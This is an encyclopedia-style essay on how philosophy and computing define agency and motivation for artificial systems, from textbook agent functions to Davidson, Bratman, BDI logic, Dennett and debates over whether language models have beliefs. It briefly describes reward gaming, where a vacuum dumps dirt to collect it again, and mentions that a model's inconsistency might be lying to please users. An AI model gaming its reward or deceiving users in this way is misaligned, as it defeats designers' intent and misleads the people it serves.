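# Definitions of agency and motivation for artificial systems

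## What is being defined, and the terms the debate uses

In philosophy an agent is, most generally, a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity, though some writers use the word for the capacity itself. Computer scientists, economists and biologists use both words in their own ways, for things as different as a bacterium, a buyer in a market and a program that answers email. In accounts of agency, philosophers try to explain what separates a system that acts from one to which things merely happen, and in accounts of motivation, what such a system acts for. They developed many of these accounts with people and animals in mind. AI systems are an awkward new case, because companies sell them as "agents" while people disagree about what the name implies.

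The difference between doing something and having it happen to you is familiar from ordinary life. Your arm can go up because you raise it, or because someone tickles you in your sleep. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the arm's going up from your raising it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry presents this as the classic form of the field's central question. The entry also distinguishes animal behavior from the activity of inanimate things. Fire is active with respect to the log it burns, but ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that fire does not.

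Machines are hard to classify by either distinction. A machine isn't alive, and an engineer can in principle trace each of its movements to current, code and input, as with the fire. But it may also keep correcting its course until it reaches a particular state, as the cat does. The traditional answer to Wittgenstein is that a desire or an act of will caused the arm to rise. That doesn't help much here, because whether a machine has anything of the sort is what is in dispute.

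Appearances are also an unreliable guide to agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry notes that people readily attribute beliefs and desires to moving animated shapes. The behavior of real animals can mislead observers too. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times if the entomologist keeps moving it. Anyone who saw only the undisturbed sequence would credit her with more foresight than she has.

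### The broad sense and the narrow sense

The wasp story comes from Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, which also gives computing its best-known definition. An agent, for them, is anything one can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They call each input a percept, and they describe the agent's behaviour by an *agent function*

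$$f : P^* \to A$$

where $P^*$ is the set of possible percept histories and $A$ the set of actions. Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the current square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. That rule is a complete agent function.

The *agent program* is what runs inside the machine and produces the agent function. A few lines of code can do the vacuum cleaner's job, and so can a long table listing an action for every possible history. For chess, such a table would need at least $10^{150}$ entries, so no one could build it, but it would have the same agent function as a clever program that made the same moves. Both would count as agents under the textbook definition, but philosophers who think agency depends on what goes on inside a system have reason to treat them differently.

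Russell and Norvig's definition is broad enough that, as they observe, a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =". They think this would teach us nothing about calculators, and they offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) argued that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They instead defined an agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and whose output doesn't normally change its later input. It includes a thermostat, which they accepted with some amusement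 as necessary to have a definition at all.

Philosophers usually use the narrow sense, in which agency is the performance of intentional actions, things done on purpose and typically for a reason. Unintended effects of these actions can also count as things you did. If you switch on a light intentionally and this alerts a burglar, you alerted the burglar, even if you didn't mean to. The dominant theory explains intentional actions by the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause them, so whether a machine qualifies depends on what it takes to have those states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency reports no obvious obstacle for philosophers who attribute such states wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, but calls the matter far from obvious for those who require the right internal representations. Many philosophers also recognise simpler kinds of agency that need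 no mental representation, so a system without agency in the narrow sense may still have another kind.

Switching between the two senses of "agent" causes confusion. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) contrasts the everyday agent, an autonomous being that deliberates and sometimes bears moral responsibility, with the technical one, a program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps in a loop. A company can let its customers assume the everyday meaning, then retreat to the technical one when challenged. The word also has an ambiguity much older than AI. As Franklin and Graesser point out, "agent" can mean one who acts, or one who acts in place of another with permission, as an estate agent does. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", draws on the second meaning, which doesn't imply that the agent has purposes of its own.

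### Whether the word is still usable

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, illustrates the problem with two papers on "agents" from one AI conference. In one, the agents are several language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are learners that play hide and seek in a simulated world. A test built for one kind of agent may measure nothing relevant in the other. Bent proposes minimum requirements that basic chatbots don't meet: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, pursuit of adaptable goals through several planned steps, and some record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. She avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight and instead speaks of degrees of "agenticness". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard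 definition.

Engineers may be closer to agreement than this suggests. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" and, with a language model's help, sorted them into 13 groups. By September 2025, he had settled on defining a language model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison 2025, *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). This describes well how people build these systems, but it doesn't address the philosophical question. Willison acknowledges as much when he adds that AI agents, despite the name, cannot form their own goals as humans can.

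*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the main public inventory of such products, covered 67 systems and stated that no widely accepted definition exists. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30. Like the first edition, it neither chooses among the existing definitions nor adds another. A footnote says that words like "pursue" and "choose" are "shorthand for computational processes" and attribute no human-like intentionality, consciousness or agency.

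An inventory still needs a rule for what goes in, though. Staufer and colleagues required all of the following:

- autonomy, meaning that the system can do most of a task by itself while relying on a person for critical decisions;
- goal complexity, which in practice meant reliably making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions;
- the ability to change its environment directly, with write access to a computer and a choice of tools;
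- generality, meaning that it can handle loosely specified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The Index's thresholds are sensible for deciding which products to document, but presumably nobody thinks a system changes fundamentally at the third tool call. A system's place in the Index is no evidence about whether it acts in the narrow sense.

### Four questions

Much of the confusion comes from treating several questions as one. The first is whether a system is an agent at all. Some accounts answer yes or no. Others treat agency as a matter of degree, and for these the useful notion is *goal-directedness*, the extent to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome.

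*Motivation* here means whatever in a system determines what it pursues and how strongly, and a *motive* is the particular goal or desire that explains a piece of behaviour. Goals can be *terminal*, pursued for themselves, or *instrumental*, pursued as a means to something else. A hungry mouse may want cheese for its own sake and the left-hand tunnel only because it leads to the cheese. One can be sure that a system is an agent without knowing its motives. It can also be unclear whose motives they are. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments*, by Poole and Mackworth, describes a thermostat as having preferences "embedded" in it and says that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer.

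The *subject* is the thing that has the beliefs, goals or experiences. It seems easy to identify with a mouse but is unclear with software, because one trained model can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, each with different instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability, examines what separates one AI agent from another and when the same agent persists over time, and compares these questions to the old puzzles about personal identity.

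The last question is how anyone could tell whether a system has motives. An experimenter could in principle reconstruct a system's whole agent function by trying inputs and recording outputs, but would still not know which program produced it. Behaviour alone may therefore not reveal motives that depend on the program, though a complete record of behaviour would be enough if motives are only patterns in it. So people who disagree about the evidence for a system's motives often disagree about what a motive is.

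### Terms from machine learning and decision theory

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks an action given its input. A thermostat's policy can be stated in one sentence, while a large neural network's policy is an enormous mathematical function that no one wrote by hand.

*Reinforcement learning* is training that adjusts a policy so as to raise a number called *reward*, which depends on the effects of the system's actions. In the standard picture, from Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the learner takes an action, the environment answers with a new situation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Later rewards usually count for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity whose expected value the learner tries to maximise at step $t$ as

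$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and $\gamma$ sets how much the future matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the tenth step from now adds about 0.39. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

Textbooks say that the agent "seeks" reward. This is harmless as a description of the training process but a substantial claim about the program's psychology. Training could raise a program's reward without making the finished program desire reward, and researchers dispute whether and when training produces that desire. The reward can also fail to measure what the designer wanted. Russell and Norvig imagine scoring a vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it collects. Its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

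A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, an option's value is the sum of its possible outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by its probability. If a crumb is worth 1 to the mouse and a whole piece of cheese 3, an even chance of the whole piece or nothing is worth 1.5, and the mouse should prefer it to a certain crumb. A utility function may be only an observer's summary of what a system prefers, not written down anywhere inside it, whereas reward is a signal that a training process computes.

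A *causal model* is a graph of variables, with arrows for causal links, that can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. In a model of a heated room, one arrow runs from the temperature at the thermostat's sensor to the heater, and another from the heater to the room's later temperature. The model implies that warming the sensor with a match will turn the heater off, and that switching the heater off by hand will cool the room. A record of past temperatures and heater activity might show that the two vary together without showing which drives which.

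A *language model* is a neural network that produces text in response to text. A *language model agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that these agents are new because they can construct a new course of action after being given a goal in ordinary language, whereas older autonomous software carries out a policy that a developer fixed in advance.

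### Five example systems

Definitions are easier to compare when each has to give a verdict on the same cases, and five will serve throughout.

The first is a *thermostat* set to 20 degrees, which turns a heater on below that temperature and off above it. The *mouse looking for cheese* is the only one of the five that is not artificial, and the one that most people would readily say has a goal. The *game-playing program* was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each win. Its training is over and its policy is fixed, so it now plays without receiving any reward.

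The remaining two can contain the same language model. The *chat model* receives one question, writes an answer and stops, with no tools and no memory of the exchange afterwards. The *language model agent* has to find and repair a fault in a large program. It works for hours, reading files, running tests and dropping approaches that fail. If a definition of agency covers only the second system, agency must come from the loop, the tools or the task, since the model is the same.

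The broad definitions already disagree about these cases. Only some of the verdicts below appear in the original sources, and the others come from applying each definition's stated criteria.

| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Bent | Staufer and colleagues (agency criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No: it reacts without planning | No |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | Probably, though she writes only about AI | Not applicable |
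| Game-playing program | Yes | Yes, within the game | Unclear: its target is fixed | No: it does one thing |
| Chat model, one answer | Yes | Probably not: it runs once | No | No: it only converses |
| Language model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with write access and a choice of tools |

The chat model's "probably not" depends on what counts as its environment. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If the text so far counts as the environment, the model's output affects what it senses later, and the model comes close to meeting Franklin and Graesser's definition for the few seconds it takes to write a paragraph. If the environment is the world outside the conversation, the model doesn't meet the definition.

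## Agency as acting on beliefs, desires and intentions

Agency in the narrow sense means doing things on purpose, so anyone who uses the term this way must explain what "on purpose" means. The standard account goes back to the 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* with remarks on what he had since come to doubt. Roughly, you do something on purpose when a belief and a desire give you a reason to do it and also cause you to do it, in the right way.

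Davidson called the belief and desire together a *primary reason*. The desire is a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and can be anything from a passing urge to a sense of duty. The belief is that a particular action is of that kind. If you want to light the room and believe that flipping this switch would light it, you have a primary reason to flip the switch.

When Davidson wrote the essay, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. They said that causal claims rest on laws we learn from repeated cases, whereas we can know why a friend turned on the light without knowing any law. Davidson agreed that causal claims rest on laws, but he thought reasons could still be causes. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. You might want to read and also want to annoy a neighbour who hates the light, but turn it on only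 to read. Both desires give you a reason, but you acted only on the first, and Davidson thought this difference had to be causal. He held that one event can cause another even if no one can state a law that connects them in terms of reasons.

A machine could be an agent under this definition, which doesn't mention neurons or living tissue. It would qualify if it had states that count as beliefs and desires, and if those states caused its behaviour in the right way. The second condition is hard to spell out, even when the agent is a person.

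### "In the right way"

Davidson himself gave the best-known counterexample in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand goes slack and the man falls. *On deviant causal chains* points out that the climber's belief and desire both rationalise and causally explain what happened. Yet he did not let go intentionally. Brewer thinks it would be misleading at best to say that the climber dropped the man out of weariness with holding him, because the belief and desire gave *a* reason for letting go but were not the reason for which it happened.

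The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the climber with a nephew who sets out to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, the nephew accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew at least acted, by driving, before the coincidence occurred. Requiring events to follow the agent's plan closely enough could deal with his case, but not with the climber's, because the climber's whole plan was for his grip to loosen, and it did.

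It is hard to justify excluding nervousness from the causal chain, because people do many things on purpose while nervous, and it isn't obvious what makes nervousness a worse link than the ordinary signals from brain to hand. Requiring the desire to cause the movement directly fails for a similar reason, since every movement has intermediate steps. A better idea is to require that the movement be sensitive to what the agent wants. If the climber had wanted to let out only a foot of rope, an intentional movement of his hand would have let out a foot, whereas fright would have loosened his grip just the same. The lack of sensitivity seems close to what is wrong with the case, but this amounts to saying that the climber lacked control of his hand. The theory was supposed to explain control by an agent, so its defenders have to describe the right kind of sensitivity without assuming that an agent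 is already in charge.

In a footnote to his 1963 essay, Davidson anticipated a full set of sufficient conditions for intentional action. He gave up on finding them, and later conceded that his 1973 essay contradicted the footnote. Alvin Goldman suggested leaving the problem to science. Most defenders of the causal theory have kept looking for a philosophical solution but have not agreed on one.

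The climber's problem could also arise in machines. Suppose a program has the goal of shutting down the server it runs on. Before it issues any command, the computation that represents this goal triggers a memory fault, and the server crashes. The goal caused the outcome that would satisfy it, but the program did not shut down the server on purpose. So finding a goal inside a machine and showing that it causes the machine's behaviour is not enough to meet the requirements of the standard theory.

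### Reasons, guidance and plans

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), identified intentional actions by whether a certain question "Why?" applies to them, rather than by a special kind of cause. The question asks for the person's reason for acting. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, as would a climber who let go because his hand slipped. The question still applies if the answer is "No particular reason."

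Anscombe also thought that we know what we are intentionally doing without observing ourselves or inferring it. In her example, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has written down the wrong thing, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has bought the wrong thing. Our knowledge of our own intentional actions is like the shopper's list, in that our behaviour is supposed to match it.

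This matters for language models because they readily answer "Why?", but the answer alone is weak evidence, even from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson of experiments in which participants gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been the real ones. A language model agent that explains why it edited a file can also reread the record of its earlier steps, as the detective could. To pass Anscombe's test, it would need something that works like the shopper's list, guiding its behaviour and letting it correct mistakes in what it does.

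Harry Frankfurt objected to causal theories in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He argued that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it happens, regardless of what came before. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the driver is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. The climber isn't guiding his hand. Frankfurt's account includes simple animals. A spider walking across the floor is guiding its legs, but a spider whose legs a boy is pulling with strings is not.

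Guidance avoids the puzzle about causal history, but it requires an account of what counts as guidance by the agent. Your pupils widen and narrow usefully as the light changes, but a mechanism guides them, not you. Frankfurt therefore needed to distinguish guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent. We can usually tell the two apart in an animal, but it is much less clear what the distinction would be in software that consists entirely of mechanisms.

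Frankfurt's other contribution, from 1971, is the claim that persons differ from other agents in having *second-order desires*, which are desires about which desires to have and act on. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. David Velleman saw in such cases a flaw in the standard theory. If you can disown the desire that moves you, being moved by a desire isn't enough to make you the one acting. Alfred Mele replied that the addict does act, though defectively, and that no desire could take the agent's place anyway, because desires don't deliberate or decide. Mele seems right, in which case a machine wouldn't have to care about its own motives to be an agent, though it might have to in order to be a person.

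Michael Bratman's addition, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), has had the most influence on computing. Bratman argued that an intention is a distinct state, not a combination of belief and desire. You can want to spend Saturday in Paris and also want to spend it at home, knowing that you can't do both, but you can't sensibly *intend* both. Once you intend to go to Paris, you stop weighing the alternatives, start looking for a train and turn down a lunch invitation. The intention settles what you will do and leaves you to work out how, and you don't reconsider it unless something important changes. Davidson had moved in a similar direction. He first assumed that intending would be easy to explain once one understood acting with an intention, but later came to think that intending was the basic notion.

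### Beliefs, desires and intentions in software

The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned Bratman's idea into a logic in "Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture" (1991). BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Their logic represents the future as a tree whose branches at each point are the choices open to the agent. The agent's beliefs, goals and intentions each correspond to a set of these trees. As in Bratman's account, intentions are a separate component. An agent can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending to be hurt.

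Rao and Georgeff also wrote down rules for when an agent should drop an intention. What they called a single-minded agent obeys

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\textit{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi) \rightarrow \textit{inevitable}\,\big[\mathrm{INTEND}(\textit{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\ \mathsf{U}\ (\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\textit{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big]$$

where $\varphi$ is the state the agent intends to bring about, $\Diamond$ means "at some time", *inevitable* means "on every branch", *optional* means "on at least one branch" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". In words, the agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded or stops believing that success is possible. A single-minded robot that is fetching a parcel would stop on picking it up, or on concluding that the parcel is out of reach. A blindly committed agent would stop only in the first case.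 An open-minded one would also stop if fetching the parcel were no longer among its goals.

The logic captures much of what Bratman said about how intentions persist and constrain one another, but it assumes that the agent has beliefs, desires and intentions. In a working BDI program, a programmer typically decides which data structures to label "beliefs" and supplies a library of plans. The engineering is the same whether or not those "beliefs" are about anything beyond what the programmer uses them for. The program also doesn't need non-observational knowledge or second-order desires. The climber's problem hardly comes up, because the program looks up its current intention and executes the next step.

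Language models, by contrast, have no parts labelled as beliefs or intentions, so philosophers have to look for states that qualify as either.

### Do language models have these states?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. A system needs both to have beliefs and desires.

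Their main evidence on the first part is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening that the researchers had left out of the training data. Li's group then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. They might have computed the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers also edited the activity that seemed to encode a square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model uses the information.

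Goldstein and Levinstein argue from this and similar work that language models meet five conditions philosophers have placed on representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world and affect what the models do. The states also mirror the structure of what they represent. For example, GPT-3, given the numerical colour codes for a few shades of red, could work out codes for blues. Training selects for useful states somewhat as evolution does. The remaining condition is that a system's states should interact as they would in ordinary reasoning. The evidence for this is more mixed, because some models that do well on standard tests have rather incoherent internal maps. This condition matters a lot for the standard theory, since an agent has to be able to use its beliefs as premises in working out what to do.

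Goldstein and Levinstein firmly conclude that language models have internal representations, but they reach no verdict on whether the models have dispositions to act. They see little problem in a language model being able only to write text, since a person who could only write would still have beliefs and desires, and some models control robots. They worry more that slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as the pursuit of any one goal. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have one steady underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and the apparent inconsistency might be a kind of lying.

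These replies would attribute different desires to the same model, and Goldstein and Levinstein didn't have enough evidence to choose between them. Their evidence came largely from GPT-3 and GPT-4 playing short economic games. In one game, a player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 made more generous offers if it had previously played the responder, while GPT-4's offers stayed the same. Researchers can observe far more behaviour in a language model agent that works on one task for hours. Steady pursuit of a task within one run would support the first reply, but it wouldn't show that the model has a goal that persists when the prompt changes.

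**Meaning and intention.** Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs mean nothing, however useful readers find them, because the models lack the intentions that meaning requires. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment depends on which she meant, even if everyone else can see a cricket bat in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from such cases, arguing that marks on a page have no meaning of their own and that the conventions that give them meaning vary from place to place, so a speaker's intentions have to determine which conventions apply.

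They don't require the speaker to think about her intention. They define an *implicit* intention as just a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, as when a thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". This is a modest requirement that researchers could look for in a machine. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models fail even this. A model converts text into numbered fragments, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat is meant. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing marks its input as language. Models also learn only to predict fragments of text, so if they intend anything, it is to predict the next fragment.

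The first argument is weak. The starting representation of "bat" is the same in every sentence, but, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates it using the surrounding words. The model's output depends on the updated version, which can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The second argument concerns what a type of network could process, not what a particular network has learned. Against the third, representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it, just as forming accurate beliefs is a good way to win at board games. Developers also usually follow the prediction stage with training that favours responses people rate highly.

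Any set of numbers can be interpreted in many ways, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask what would make one interpretation correct. The same question applies to patterns of firing neurons. Goldstein and Levinstein survey theories of representation meant to answer it for brains, and showing that those answers don't apply to artificial systems would require further argument.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, also link meaning to intention but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They first argue that a language model's sentences, even new ones, can inherit meaning from its training data without the model having intentions. They compare this to a page of a Shakespeare biography blowing into a faulty photocopier. The copies still refer to Shakespeare because of how they came from the original.

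Newly invented names are harder to explain this way, because they can't have inherited their reference from the training data. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It described the career of "Marion Starlight", who was apparently Robespierre. On a standard view, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for someone. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the model's developers, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader could supply this intention, and find problems with each. They conclude that such cases are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as *interpretationists* understand them. Interpretationists hold that a system has these states if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

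Lederman and Mahowald, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, think the meaning of a new name depends on someone's intention. Lederman and Mahowald argue that "Marion Starlight" appears to mean Robespierre, so there is probably an intention behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the name means nothing because there are no such intentions. It's hard to be confident about either premise, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that only the invented names lack meaning. The dispute is mainly about intentions to communicate, and a language model agent might lack those but still intend to repair a program.

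In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because they lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires. He first distinguishes *intrinsic* from *derived* intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. Your thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog, and has that meaning for you. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet holds that language models, like the thermometer, have only derived intentionality.

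Keshet also requires *commitment*, meaning that an agent must be able to treat its actions as its own and answer for them. A language model computes probabilities for possible next pieces of text and typically picks one at random. Keshet denies that this randomness amounts to a choice. He argues that generating several lines of reasoning and selecting the most consistent doesn't help either, because the model doesn't recognise any of them as a reason. A model may state that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either claim as binding.

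Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but few people claim it is. The rest of his argument is less secure. He replies to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about the causal organisation between inputs and outputs, and Othello-GPT is evidence about that organisation. He also describes training as prediction from human text in which the model never learns from its own outputs. This is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, where a model does.

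List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, first circulated in 2024, argues that machines could make genuine choices. List sets three conditions for free will: being an intentional agent, having alternative possibilities, and having causal control over one's actions. To have causal control, a system's goals and beliefs must make the difference to what it does, meaning that it would not have acted without the intention and would still have acted with the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

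List's main point is that we can describe the same system at different levels. A computer's circuits may have only one possible next state, but a description of the computer in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out most of the detail and may leave several actions open. The same applies to people and their brain cells. If our best explanation of a system treats it as choosing between options in light of its goals, List takes that as evidence that it really does choose. He excludes systems that we can explain just as well without treating them as choosing, and he doesn't claim that any current AI system meets all three conditions.

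List and Keshet disagree less about responsibility than one might expect, since List thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thinking as well as free will. Their main disagreement is over whether a system's states must be meaningful *for the system* before it can act on them. Keshet assumes that they must, but gives no test for whether they are. List's test is at least usable, but someone who shares Keshet's assumption will say that it tests for something else.

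### The five example systems

A thermostat isn't an agent on the standard theory. Its sensor carries information about the temperature, but the device can't combine that information with anything else to work out what to do. A mechanical explanation covers all its behaviour, so the thermostat doesn't meet List's criterion for agency either.

Most people would say that the mouse turns left because it wants the cheese and believes that the cheese is on the left. Davidson would have disagreed, because he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. Others would accept that the mouse represents where the cheese is, but ask whether a simpler drive could explain its behaviour as well as a desire does. Frankfurt's account handles the case best, because the mouse is plainly guiding its own movements, whether or not it has beliefs and desires.

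Othello-GPT suggests how one might establish that the game-playing program has something like beliefs about the board. It provides little evidence about desires, because it learned to continue games legally, not to win them. A program that searches ahead for winning positions more plausibly has a goal than one that maps each position directly to a move. List wouldn't count even a chess computer that compares every available move as an agent, since one can describe it equally well as a rule that maps each position to the next.

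The chat model has language, so Davidson's objection in the mouse's case doesn't apply to it. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, it also has representations. But it has little opportunity to show a stable desire in a single answer. It also has little use for intentions in Bratman's sense, because it stops before it has many later choices that an intention could settle.

The language model agent is the strongest of the four artificial candidates. It may write a plan, work out the steps, and abandon an approach once tests show it can't succeed, much as a single-minded BDI agent would. But a written plan is an intention only if it controls what the agent does next, and in the right way. Researchers could check part of this by changing the plan halfway through. If the agent kept making the same edits, that would suggest the plan wasn't controlling them, just as the detective's list doesn't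 control what the shopper buys.

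## Agency as behaviour best predicted by attributing goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. On the standard theory, we must instead look inside a machine for states that cause its behaviour in the right way.

Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, you ignore the physical details and assume that the thing will work as designed. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or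 a battery. This prediction can fail if something stops the clock from working as designed, such as being filled with liquid helium, and you then have to return to the physical stance.

Taking the *intentional stance* toward something means treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so you can rule out most without knowing anything about the player's brain or program. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation, but Dennett thought that such explanations always rest on a background of true beliefs and ordinary wants.

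People attribute goals to nearly anything. Dennett mentions an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground. One objection is that this approach would make everything an agent. Even a lectern behaves as if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answered that we already knew the lectern would stay put and picked its beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing beliefs and desires to people, animals and computers, however, yields predictions that we often have no other practical way to make.

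This answer seems to make having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone, and who would need the intentional stance for us no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. This might suggest that, from their point of view, we have no beliefs. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss what different ways of doing the same thing have in common. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would also have ordered the shares and had the same effect on the market. How well the stance works therefore doesn't depend on whether an observer chooses to adopt it.

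Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar point about animals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and Bennett doubted that physiology would reveal anything common to all and only those behaviours. Attributing a goal to the animal is useful because it unifies them. Attributing one to a thermostat is much less useful, since a thermostat responds to one kind of input by flipping one switch.

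### Real patterns

Some readers took the emphasis on prediction to mean that beliefs are just useful fictions. Dennett (1991) denied this in *Real Patterns*, using a definition of pattern from Gregory Chaitin's work on randomness. Suppose you want to send someone a picture made of 900 black and white dots. You can always send it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black bars with a few stray dots, you can send a shorter message that describes the bars and lists the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

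Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it was, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. Anyone can work out the future of the grid exactly from this rule. In principle, someone could also build a computer out of the cells and have it play chess. An observer who knew only the rule would have to track a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps to predict the computer's next move, while an observer who recognised a chess player could just look for a good move. The second observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it. He thought that saving so much effort was well worth some errors, and that we accept the same trade-off when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him.

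The same data can contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagined two observers who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman. Both predict her behaviour well and treat their wrong predictions as noise, but they sometimes disagree about what she will do next. Dennett held that if neither can improve on this, there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs and desires is really hers. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover a machine's true motive, because two accounts of the motive might fit its past behaviour about equally well and still give different predictions in a case that matters.

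### The lookup table

Russell and Norvig's impossibly long chess table, with a move for every possible history of the game, is an example of a *lookup table*. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined one for conversation. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, but his objection applies to any account on which the right behaviour is enough, including Dennett's.

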